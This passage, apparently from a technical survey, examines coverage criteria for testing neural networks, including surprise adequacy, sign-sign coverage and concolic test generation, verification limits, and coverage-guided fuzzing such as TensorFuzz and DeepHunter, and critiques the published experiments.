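To see how DSA works, suppose the two-pixel network from the start was trained on only two images, (0.6, 0.4) in class A and (0.4, 0.6) in class B. Their traces over the hidden neurons are (0.5, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.2), which are 0.283 apart. PGD's adversarial example, (0.58, 0.42), has the trace (0.5, 0.16, 0). Reversing the attack gives a harmless image, (0.62, 0.38), with the trace (0.5, 0.24, 0). This change is equally large but makes the network more confident in the correct answer. Both traces are 0.04 from the trace of the class A training image. The network keeps the harmless image in class A, so its DSA is 0.04 / 0.283 = 0.14. It puts the adversarial image in class B, whose training trace is 0.256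 away, so that image's DSA is 0.256 / 0.283 = 0.91.

DSA can therefore catch an error that neuron coverage misses because the adversarial image activates the same neurons as its neighbour. DSA compares each image with training images from the class the network predicts, so when a tiny change to the image changes the prediction, the reference images change too and the distance rises sharply. A correctly classified image close to the boundary between two classes can also get a high score.

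Surprise coverage turns these scores into a criterion for a whole suite. It divides the interval from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test's score:

$$SC(T) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\, i : \exists x \in T,\ SA(x) \in \big(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\, U\tfrac{i}{n}\big] \Big\}\Big|.$$

SA stands for either LSA or DSA, and the corresponding coverage scores are LSC and DSC. With U = 2 and four buckets, the harmless and the adversarial image above fill one bucket each, for a DSC of 50%. A third image with a DSA of 0.3 would add nothing, because its bucket is already filled. The upper bound U is needed because surprise has no limit, and Kim and colleagues regard a very surprising input as probably irrelevant, like a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. They set U by hand, and for LSC it ranged from 5 on one driving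 network to 2,000 on MNIST. The coverage score therefore depends on U and n, just as a neuron coverage score depends on its threshold.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, measured how quickly these criteria saturate. For a LeNet-5 network, they repeatedly selected the MNIST test image that added the most coverage, until coverage matched that of all 10,000 images.

| Criterion | Maximum from 10,000 images | Images needed to reach it |
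| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 84% | 22 |
| SNAC | 14% | 35 |
| NBC | 8% | 38 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 66% | 86 |
| LSC, 1,000 buckets | 22% | 220 |
| DSC, 1,000 buckets | 53% | 531 |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 63% | 8,814 |

KMNC is the only criterion for which most of the images add coverage, and the selection took more than nine hours on this small network. One image reaches at most one of a neuron's 1,000 sections, so the score rises slowly. Almost every image also has the same KMNC score on its own, so the criterion is useless for judging a single test. SNAC and NBC stop rising almost as soon as neuron coverage does, but at a low score. Ordinary test images cannot cover the remaining 86% of SNAC, and the score does not show whether any realistic digit could.

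### Separating adversarial from ordinary images

To find out whether surprise separates adversarial from ordinary images, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the surprise scores of 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on 9,000 more of each. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The attacks included BIM-A, which conventionally stops as soon as the network errs, and BIM-B, a version of the same attack that runs for a fixed number of steps.

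| Dataset and score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, DSA, all neurons | 98.3% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, LSA, first layer | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, LSA, last hidden layer | 93.3% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, all neurons | 76.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, deepest layer | 70.4% | 70.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
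| CIFAR-10, LSA, third pooling layer | 63.5% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 67.6% | 56.2% |

DSA works very well on MNIST and moderately well on CIFAR-10. LSA's performance depends heavily on the layer. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, CW examples were less surprising than ordinary digits, so the figure falls below 50%. In their introduction, Kim and colleagues quote 100% for MNIST and 94.53% for CIFAR-10. Both figures come from favourable combinations of layer and attack, and a tester who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the layer that way. The five attacks also weren't designed to keep surprise low, which an attacker who knew about the detector would try to do.

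Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated the MNIST test on 100 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. They measured how well surprise separates altered images from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly. On FGSM examples, the average AUC was 0.97 for DSA and 0.92 for LSA, close to the original results. On digits with realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast, the averages fell to 0.84 and 0.78. LSA's AUC on the FGSM examples also varied between networks, from 0.88 to 0.96.

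Unaltered images provide better evidence that surprise is related to errors. Kim and colleagues sorted ordinary test images by surprise and found that accuracy was lower on the more surprising ones. This supports the surprise score of a single image as a sign of likely error, but surprise coverage is a different measure. It rewards a test suite for spreading its images over all levels of surprise, including the low levels where the network rarely errs.

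Kim and colleagues ran a retraining experiment to show that this spread is useful. They drew 100 adversarial images at random from the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the surprise range, or from the whole range. They trained the network on each sample for five more epochs and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images, averaging over 20 runs. The largest improvement, which they reported as "up to 77.5%", came from FGSM examples on MNIST with DSA. Accuracy was 15.6% after retraining on the lowest quarter and 27.7% after retraining on the whole range. The difference is 12 percentage points, or 77.5% of the smaller figure, and the better network still misclassified nearly three quarters of the adversarial images.

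The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. For FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, with surprise measured by DSA, accuracy instead fell from 14.9% to 13.1% as the range widened. Drawing at random from the whole range is almost the same as drawing at random from all the adversarial images, which requires no surprise scores. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out the most surprising images often lowers accuracy, but not that choosing by surprise beats choosing at random.

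### Why a rise on adversarial examples needs a control

Ma and colleagues reasoned that adversarial examples expose defects and raise coverage, so raising coverage could "to some extent enhance the fault detection ability" of a test suite. They added that, as in ordinary software, higher coverage doesn't necessarily expose new defects. Even so, their conclusion depends on inputs that raise coverage being faulty more often than others, and the experiment shows only that one kind of faulty input raises coverage.

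Adding adversarial examples to a test suite makes the suite larger, introduces images with altered pixels, and introduces inputs that the network mostly misclassifies. Any of these three changes might raise the coverage score.

Enlarging a test suite can by itself raise coverage considerably. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured a KMNC of 58.53% for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-20 network. Adding 5,000 CW examples raised KMNC to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

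A short calculation suggests the same for SNAC. If training and test digits come from the same distribution, the highest of a neuron's 70,000 activations is equally likely to belong to any image. It then falls among the 10,000 test images one time in seven, which predicts a SNAC of 14.3%. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5. Another 10,000 ordinary digits should take it to 25%, and on those two networks only JSMA on LeNet-4 did better. (Chance doesn't account for LeNet-1's 38.5%, or for the 4.6% and 4.7% on the ImageNet networks, where it would predict about 0.4%.)

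*DeepGauge* could easily have kept the test set the same size by replacing images instead of adding them, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) did with between 1% and 10% of the clean images. But the adversarial replacements would still differ from the originals in two ways, since they are both altered and misclassified.

Kim and colleagues' own figures suggest that the alteration matters more than the error, at least for the criteria in *DeepGauge*. They started with the CIFAR-10 test images and added adversarial examples 1,000 at a time.

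| Criterion | Test images | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSC | 46.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 61.1% | 63.2% |
| DSC | 66.2% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| KMNC | 28.8% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| NBC | 6.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.8% |
| SNAC | 12.6% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 47.1% | 47.2% | 47.7% |

Before retraining, the network's accuracy was 0.00% on both BIM-A and BIM-B examples, so the two attacks exposed equally many errors. SNAC rose by 0.1 points when the BIM-A examples were added and by 33 points for BIM-B, even though BIM-B was added later, when less was left to cover. The likely reason is that BIM-B keeps altering an input after the network has already misclassified it, which drives activations far outside their training ranges without causing more errors.

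An experiment needs a control group of harmless perturbations to separate the effect of changing an image from the effect of causing an error. For each adversarial image, the tester changes another copy of the same original by the same amount and keeps it only if the network still classifies it correctly. FGSM moves almost every pixel up or down by ε, so a good control moves every pixel by ε in a random direction, which gives the same L∞ distance and nearly the same L2 distance. The tester then adds the adversarial images to one copy of the test suite and an equal number of harmless images to another. Only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to errors. Random noise is a lenient control because a change that follows the gradient may disturb the network more than noise of the same size, even when it causes no error. Reversing the attack's step, as in the two-pixel example,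 is a stricter control.

SNAC fails this control on the two-pixel network. During training, the output of neuron h2 ranged from 0 to 0.2. The harmless image raises it to 0.24, which is above that range, so SNAC over the hidden neurons rises from 0 to one third. The adversarial image produces 0.16, which is within the range, so SNAC stays at 0. DSA passes on the same pair, with 0.14 for the harmless image and 0.91 for the adversarial one. Because the example is contrived, it doesn't show how either criterion behaves on a real network.

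*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compared adversarial and random noise on VGG-16, a real network, and found that both raised neuron coverage, with adversarial noise raising it only slightly faster. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, erroneous inputs added just 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones.

Even if a criterion passed the control, that would link it to only one kind of fault. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) objects that most studies judge coverage by its response to adversarial examples, although a network can also fail on difficult, unaltered inputs of the kind it was built for, which no attack would generate.

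## Modified condition/decision coverage for networks, and how it differs from verification

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which comes from avionics software, requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decision affects the outcome. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in a tool called DeepCover. Unlike the criteria described so far, their version requires tests to show that one neuron affects another.

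### MC/DC on two conditions

The function below should brake when the car ahead is close and the car is moving at more than a crawl.

```
def emergency(gap, speed):
    if gap < 10 and speed > 5:
        return "brake"
    return "coast"
```

Testers call the whole expression after "if" a decision and each of its two comparisons a condition. Together, the calls emergency(5, 30) and emergency(50, 3) take both branches and make each condition true once and false once. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both calls would still return the right answer.

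For each condition, MC/DC requires two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Three calls are enough here. emergency(5, 30) brakes, emergency(50, 30) differs from it only in the first condition, and emergency(5, 3) differs from it only in the second. Neither of the last two should brake, but with "or" both would, which exposes the mistake. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

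DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for airborne software from the standards body RTCA, requires MC/DC for the most critical applications (Sun, Huang et al., 2019, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*). But a network's own code has hardly any decisions that MC/DC could apply to.

### Sign-sign coverage

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron changes when it switches on or off, that is, when the weighted sum that enters its ReLU changes sign. They count a sum of exactly 0 as on. Let s(n, x) be +1 if neuron n is on for input x and −1 if it is off. Two tests x₁ and x₂ cover the pair made up of neuron i in layer k and neuron j in layer k + 1 when

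$$s(n_{k,i},x_1) \neq s(n_{k,i},x_2), \qquad s(n_{k,l},x_1) = s(n_{k,l},x_2)\ \text{ for all } l \neq i,$$

$$s(n_{k+1,j},x_1) \neq s(n_{k+1,j},x_2).$$

Sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs in adjacent layers for which the suite contains two tests that together cover the pair. The definition also allows groups of neurons in place of single ones, but then every neuron in the group must switch sign.

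Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose biases are all 0. The table shows three of the network's neurons as conditions, c1 to c3, and one neuron in the next layer as the decision d. The cells give the neurons' sums before ReLU.

| Neuron | Sum | Input (0.1, 0) | Input (0, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | 4·x1 + x2 | 0.4, on | −1, off |
| c2 | −2·x2 | 0, on | 2, on |
| c3 | x2 − x1 | −0.1, off | −1, off |
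| d | 2·c1 − 7·c2 + c3 | 0.8, on | −14, off |

From the first input to the second, c1 and d switch off while c2 and c3 keep their states, so the two inputs cover the pair (c1, d).

In Sun and colleagues' own example, the condition neuron doesn't independently affect the decision neuron, although they describe such a pair as evidence that it does. Switching c1 off removes its contribution of 0.8 and leaves the sum for d at 0, which still counts as on. c2 switches d off by rising from 0 to 2, which contributes −14. In a program, the other conditions stay fixed because each is only true or false, but a neuron can stay on while its activation changes by any amount. Sign-sign coverage therefore gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC does.

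Sun and colleagues add three variants that count changes in value as well as switches.

| Criterion | Earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign | one neuron switches, the rest keep their states | switches |
| Value-sign | values change, no neuron switches | switches |
| Sign-value | one neuron switches, the rest keep their states | keeps its state, but its value changes |
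| Value-value | values change, no neuron switches | keeps its state, but its value changes |

The tester decides what counts as a change in value, which can be a minimum difference between two activations, a minimum ratio, or an Lp distance between the activations of a group. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no minimum for the earlier layer.

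These variants matter because a network's classification can change without any neuron switching on or off. The adversarial image (0.58, 0.42) in the two-pixel example has the same activation pattern as its original, so the two images together cover no sign-sign pair.

### Finding the nearest input that flips a neuron

Few pairs of ordinary images differ in exactly one neuron of a layer, so a tester has to construct most of the tests. Sun and colleagues do this with concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tool first runs the program on a concrete input and records the conditions it met. It then reverses one condition and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the new list. After the run emergency(50, 30), which coasts because the gap is too large, the solver would need to find a gap below 10 and a speed above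 5, and might return (9, 30). Random mutation can produce inputs much faster, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that it isn't guaranteed to meet any particular test objective.

The method works on ReLU networks because fixing each neuron as on or off makes every sum a linear function of the input. Solvers can then efficiently find the closest input with the required states using linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

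Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built the tool DeepConcolic on this principle. It can start from a single input and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current tests and record every neuron's sum.
2. Choose an uncovered requirement and the test that comes closest to meeting it. For sign-sign coverage, the tool looks for a condition neuron whose sum is near 0, after adjusting for the different scales of the layers.
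3. Write down the required states. The two target neurons switch, while the rest of the condition layer and all earlier layers stay as they were.
4. Translate the states into constraints. An on neuron needs a sum of at least 0 and an off neuron a sum below 0.
5. Solve for the input closest to the chosen test. The distance has to be linear, so L∞ is suitable and L2 is not.
6. Add the solution to the suite if it is a valid input. Otherwise try again until the computing budget for that requirement runs out.

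In the example network, starting from (0.1, 0), the tool would keep c2 on and c3 off while switching off c1 and d. With c1 and c3 at 0, the sum for d is −7 × (−2·x2) = 14·x2, so the linear program is

$$\text{minimise } \max(|x_1 - 0.1|,\ |x_2|) \quad \text{such that}$$

$$4x_1 + x_2 < 0, \quad -2x_2 \geq 0, \quad x_2 - x_1 < 0, \quad 14x_2 < 0.$$

The smallest change that brings 4·x1 + x2 down from 0.4 to 0 is lowering both inputs by 0.08, to (0.02, −0.08). Going slightly further, to (0.019, −0.081), switches off both c1 and d. This input is about 0.08 from the starting input, whereas the partner in the table, (0, −1), is 1 away.

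If the linear program has no solution, the pair may still be coverable, because the program fixes one set of states for the earlier layers and a different set might work. Sun, Huang and colleagues write that the method returns a pair of inputs whenever one exists, but this is true only for the fixed states.

For networks with millions of neurons, or with other activation functions such as tanh, a gradient search replaces the linear program. It starts by altering a copy of an image from the dataset with FGSM, the one-step attack described earlier. If too many other neurons switch, it moves the copy back towards the original. Otherwise, it moves the copy further away. The search is not guaranteed to find a pair, and it closely resembles an attack because it starts with FGSM.

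### How often a covered pair is adversarial

A pair of inputs that covers two neurons is also an adversarial example if the network gives the two inputs different labels, they lie within a chosen distance of each other, and one of them is a correctly labelled image from the dataset. The linear program minimises the distance but does not require a wrong label, so most of its pairs are not adversarial examples.

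Sun and colleagues ran it on the same ten MNIST networks they had used to show how easy neuron coverage is to reach. The ranges below cover all ten.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of generated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Coverage is high throughout, but the share of adversarial examples never exceeds about a fifth for any criterion or network. Sun and colleagues plot the distances of the adversarial examples from their originals on a scale up to 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 attacks, 8/255, is about 0.03. A robust network should produce few adversarial examples at small distances. The longer version of the paper interprets the curves this way, but the 2019 version states the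 opposite, presumably by mistake.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the gradient search covered more than 90% of the sign-sign pairs, and 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. The FGSM step at the start of the search may account for part of that rate, though the same search produced a much lower rate on VGG16, a large ImageNet network. Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups from VGG16. The adversarial share was 10.5% when a condition group could contain up to 0.1% of the neurons in its layer and 14.6% when the limit was 1%. Smaller groups produced smaller changes to the image, but every adversarial example altered about half of the pixels.

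They then used larger groups and required activations above the training maximum, as neuron boundary coverage does. The adversarial share rose to 22.7%, but the largest change to a pixel averaged 3.49, compared with less than 1 in the sign-sign tests. This supports the suspicion that criteria based on training ranges respond mainly to large changes.

The share of tests that are adversarial can also help to compare networks. In one comparison, about 1.6% of the tests were adversarial for a convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons, and about 7% for one with 1,536. Testing with FGSM, a much simpler attack, gave the same ranking. This agreement makes the result more credible, but it also means the tester could have used FGSM alone to learn which network was more robust.

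Sekhon and Fleming object that sign-sign coverage doesn't account for how neurons in the same layer combine. They propose taking two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requiring each pair among the three to show all four combinations of on and off. Averaged over three LeNet networks, ten random digits covered 8.9% of these requirements, and 550 generated inputs covered 31%. They report that 87.8% of their tests exposed errors, compared with at most 11% for DeepCover on networks of similar size. But they generated their tests with DeepXplore's method, which searches for inputs on which networks disagree, while DeepCover's linear program searches only for inputs that switch neurons. The gap may therefore come entirely from the search method, so it may not be evidence for the new criterion.

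### Ordinary images, and networks of 5 to 54 layers

Sun and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects the variety of a test suite. They measured the coverage of the MNIST test images labelled 0, then added those labelled 1, and so on up to 9. Neuron coverage was already above 90% with the zeros alone, and KMNC with two sections per neuron showed the same pattern. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly linearly as they added digits. They take this as an indication that it tracks functional coverage, the share of the network's intended tasks that a suite tests.

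But each new digit also added about 1,000 images, so the suite grew tenfold as its variety increased. A control would have added more images of digits already in the suite. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that size affects coverage in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*. When they enlarged a set of MNIST images from 100 to 6,400, sign-sign coverage rose from 1.9% to 5.8% on a five-layer LeNet, from 14.4% to 35.7% on a six-layer one, and from 1.9% to 11.9% on a seven-layer one. These values are far below the 87% to 100% that Sun and colleagues reached by constructing tests for their networks.

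Li and colleagues mainly aimed to compare coverage across ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. They used MNIST test images for the LeNets and CIFAR-10 test images for the others. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Network | Layers | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.45 | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | KMNC, k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 5 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 60.2 |
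| | 6 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| | 7 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| VGG | 11 | 82.5 | 48.2 | 88.3 |
| | 13 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| | 16 | 83.2 | 45.8 | 85.5 |
| | 19 | 77.1 | 41.5 | 86.2 |
| ResNet | 21 | 97.3 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| | 37 | 95.1 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| | 54 | 98.0 | 58.9 | 82.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage decreases with depth in the VGG and ResNet networks but nearly triples between five and seven layers in the LeNets. The LeNet result contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that neuron coverage decreases as depth increases. Deeper LeNets add fully connected layers, while deeper VGG networks add convolutional layers, so the type of neuron changes along with the depth. KMNC hardly depends on depth within any family.

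Their figures for top-k neuron coverage are harder to use. On the five-layer LeNet, the score falls from 96% to 29% as k rises from 5 to 35. This is impossible under the usual definition, because a neuron among the top 5 is also among the top 35. They measured the MC/DC variants only on the three LeNets, where sign-sign coverage rises and then falls with depth. They didn't measure robustness, so the study can't show whether a difference in coverage between two networks reflects a difference in safety.

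### Which criteria subsume which

Sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage, just as branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Each neuron in a covered pair is on in one of the two tests and off in the other, so a suite that covers every pair turns on every neuron at least once.

Safety coverage is stricter still. It originally divided the space of possible inputs into small boxes and required one test in each. Sun and colleagues redefine it to require one test for every activation pattern that some input can produce. Each pattern belongs to a region of the input space, and there may be enormously many. In the two-pixel network, ignoring exact ties, the lines x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 = x2 divide the square of possible images into four such regions.

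In the longer paper, Sun and colleagues argue that safety coverage subsumes sign-sign coverage because it enumerates all activation patterns. This isn't quite true, because no tests can cover certain neuron pairs. In the six-neuron network used to explain DeepXplore, g1 receives h1 + h2, which is never negative, so g1 never switches off. A suite can therefore include every possible pattern and still leave all pairs with g1 uncovered. The claim holds if we exclude the pairs that no tests can cover. Whether two tests cover a pair depends only on their activation patterns, so a suite with every possible pattern contains two tests that cover each remaining pair.

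According to the paper, the value-based variants also subsume the criteria from *DeepGauge*, but only "for a suitable function g", where g defines what counts as a change in value. To subsume neuron boundary coverage, for example, g has to require an activation above the training maximum, which the doubling rule from the experiments doesn't do.

Subsumption applies only to test suites that achieve full coverage. It doesn't establish whether 90% sign-sign coverage is better than full neuron coverage, or whether the stricter criterion finds more errors per test.

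### From exhaustive coverage to a proof

Even full safety coverage doesn't verify a network, because a single region can contain both right and wrong answers, as in the two-pixel example. A proof would also need to show that the result at each tested point holds for the points around it.

Linearity makes a proof possible. Within a region, A's lead over B is a linear function of the pixels, so a linear program can find its lowest value. If we solve one such program for every region, or part of a region, inside the area of interest and every minimum is above zero, we have verified the network there without needing any tests.

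A Lipschitz bound is another way. A function f has Lipschitz constant c if

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \leq c\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2,$$

so its output can't change more than c times as fast as its input. For A's lead in the two-pixel network, measured against L∞ distance, c is 6. In the region around (0.6, 0.4) the lead is 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 0.5, so changing both pixels by ε changes the lead by at most 6ε, and no other region is steeper. The lead at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.1. This one test therefore proves that the answer stays A at every point closer than 0.1/6, or about 0.017. That agrees with the earlier results, which were a proof at radius 0.01 and an adversarial example at 0.02.

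To verify a larger area this way, we need enough tests for their proven squares to cover all of it. That is easy with two pixels, but an MNIST digit has 784. If each proven box is half as wide as the area in every dimension, covering the area takes 2⁷⁸⁴ tests, a number with 237 digits.

The bound is also hard to obtain. Sun and colleagues note that finding the smallest valid c is NP-hard, and a needlessly large c makes every proven box smaller. DeepConcolic can search for two inputs that violate a proposed c. Finding such a pair refutes the bound, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it, just as a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

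### What makes exact verification hard

Checking one activation pattern takes little computation, but a verifier may have to check a great many patterns. The total computation depends mainly on how many neurons can switch within the area of interest. No neuron can switch in the square of radius 0.01 around (0.6, 0.4), so one linear program is enough. At radius 0.15, h2 and h3 can switch but h1 can't, which gives four combinations to check. With 50 neurons that can switch, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking them at one linear program per second would take about 36 million years.

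Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given coverage requirement is NP-complete. One such requirement is that the network mislabels some input in a given box, and deciding whether this can be met is also NP-complete. Running the network on a counterexample quickly confirms it, but every known algorithm for deciding whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

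Practical verifiers avoid most of the combinations. They first compute rough limits on each neuron's sum over the whole area to identify the neurons that can't switch. If the limits on the outputs already rule out a wrong answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, with one undecided neuron on in one half and off in the other, and computes tighter limits for each half. A method that uses only the rough limits is much faster, but it can flag safe networks as unsafe.

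In 2018 and 2019, Sun and colleagues put the limit of exact constraint-based methods at a few hundred hidden neurons, about the size of their ten MNIST networks. Today's verification tools compete annually in VNN-COMP. In the 2025 round, the organisers evaluated the tools on hardware of equal cost, and entrants had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round compares tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so size is evidently still an obstacle.

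Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the number of neurons. A large network may be easy to verify over a tiny input region where few neurons switch, while a small one may be infeasible to verify over a wide region.

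## TensorFuzz and coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on randomly altered inputs and watching for failures. The most successful fuzzers for ordinary software, such as AFL, use code coverage as feedback. They keep an altered input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, and then alter it further. Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow adapted this method to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*. AFL had succeeded even though more sophisticated techniques existed, so they saw room for a similarly simple tool for networks.

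### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer maintains a corpus, a growing collection of inputs that it can alter. The corpus starts with a few valid inputs, the seeds.

```
corpus = seeds
failures = []
while time remains:
    parent = choose(corpus)
    child = mutate(parent)
    activations, output = run(network, child)
    if oracle(child, output) == "wrong":
        failures.append(child)
    if is_new(activations):
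        corpus.append(child)
```

The last two checks are independent, so an input can be wrong, new, both or neither. A child that enters the corpus can become a parent, so small changes can add up over many rounds.

TensorFuzz mutates an image by adding white noise, a small random amount at each pixel, and the tester can limit the total distance from the original seed. It mutates text by deleting, adding or replacing one character. The oracle is any check that the tester supplies.

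To choose a parent, TensorFuzz favours recent additions. If input k entered the corpus at time t_k, the probability of choosing it at time t is

$$p(c_k,t) = \frac{e^{t_k-t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j-t}}.$$

If the corpus gained one input at every step, TensorFuzz would choose the newest input 63% of the time and one of the newest five 99% of the time. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested a version of this selection rule that drew from the five newest inputs and one random input. On average across four image datasets, 7% of the seeds led to a failure under this version, compared with 65% under the rule from DeepHunter, a later fuzzer.

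### A coverage test based on distance

Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, and sign-sign coverage too closely tied to ReLUs and tidy layers. They wanted a test that would work on any architecture. TensorFuzz stores the activation vectors of earlier inputs in an archive A and counts an input x as new if its own vector α(x) is more than a distance L from all of them:

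$$\min_{a \in A} \lVert \alpha(x) - a \rVert_2 > L.$$

Odena and Goodfellow often got good results when the vector included only the logits, or only the layer before them. An approximate nearest-neighbour search speeds up the comparison, though it can overlook a close match and therefore keep an input that isn't new.

On the two-pixel network, the seed (0.6, 0.4) has the logits 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the distance threshold L is 0.1. A mutant at (0.59, 0.41) has the logits 0.54 and 0.5, which are 0.06 away from the seed's, so the fuzzer discards it. The misclassified image (0.58, 0.42) is 0.12 away and enters the corpus. So does the correctly classified image (0.62, 0.38), which is 0.12 away in the opposite direction. Neuron coverage would have kept none of these mutants, because they all have the same activation pattern as the seed. The distance test detects smaller changes than neuron coverage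 does, but it doesn't distinguish steps towards the error from steps away from it.

The tester must choose the distance threshold L. If L is too small, almost every mutant counts as new and the feedback carries no information, while if it is too large, the corpus stops growing. The test also can't express coverage as a percentage, because nobody knows in advance how many activation vectors a network can produce that are all more than L apart.

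### Three comparisons with random search

| Target | TensorFuzz | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A numerical error in a digit classifier | found in 10 of 10 runs | found in 0 of 10 runs |
| Disagreements between 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a classifier | found for about 70% of the images tried | none |
| Ten forbidden words from a language model | 6 | 1 |

The numerical error was a NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for undefined calculations such as zero times infinity. Odena and Goodfellow had deliberately written the classifier's loss function badly so that some input might trigger one. No MNIST image did, nor did any of the 100,000 random samples in each of ten runs. The 2019 version of *TensorFuzz* also reports finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories.

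In its second experiment, TensorFuzz shortened a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as engineers do to make networks smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, a generous limit. Rounding changes the logits only slightly, so the versions should disagree mainly where two classes nearly tie. An adversarial attack could search for such ties directly, but the paper doesn't compare the fuzzer with one.

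The language model was a small network, trained on Shakespeare, that continued a given text one character at a time. Each method had 24 hours to find opening texts that made the model produce a forbidden word or repeat a word many times in a row. Both methods found texts that caused repetition. TensorFuzz did better on forbidden words, but each method ran only once.

TensorFuzz beat random search, but coverage may not have been the reason. TensorFuzz also mutates inputs it has already mutated, and the paper doesn't state whether the random search did. If the random search mutated only the original seeds, its inputs would have stayed much closer to them. A fairer control would be a fuzzer that chooses which mutants to keep at random rather than by coverage.

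### What DeepHunter and DLFuzz change

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, replaced white noise with eight image transformations: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, translation, scaling, shearing and rotation. Each image may undergo only one of the last four, because repeated geometric changes can make it unrecognisable. The others can repeat within a limit. Changes to a small share of the pixels can be of any size, but if more pixels change, none may change too much. Because even a slight rotation alters many pixels, the tool measures these changes relative to the image after any geometric transformation. In the conference version, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that 98% of the mutants kept their meaning.

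DeepHunter processes images in batches for speed and favours batches it has rarely mutated. The tester can choose any of six coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and those from *DeepGauge*. DeepHunter adds failing images to the results but does not return them to the pool.

On ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. DeepHunter then kept no new mutants, so every later mutant was one transformation away from an existing batch, and the run found no errors. The other five criteria each found between 6,100 and 7,900 on the same network. This suggests that the coverage check helped mainly by letting changes accumulate, which would also happen if mutants were kept at random. A larger rise in coverage didn't reliably bring more errors. KMNC rose from 29% to 76% on average, by far the largest increase, yet on the three digit-recognition networks, guiding the search by KMNC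 found only 600 to 1,100 errors, compared with 2,900 to 6,900 for neuron coverage.

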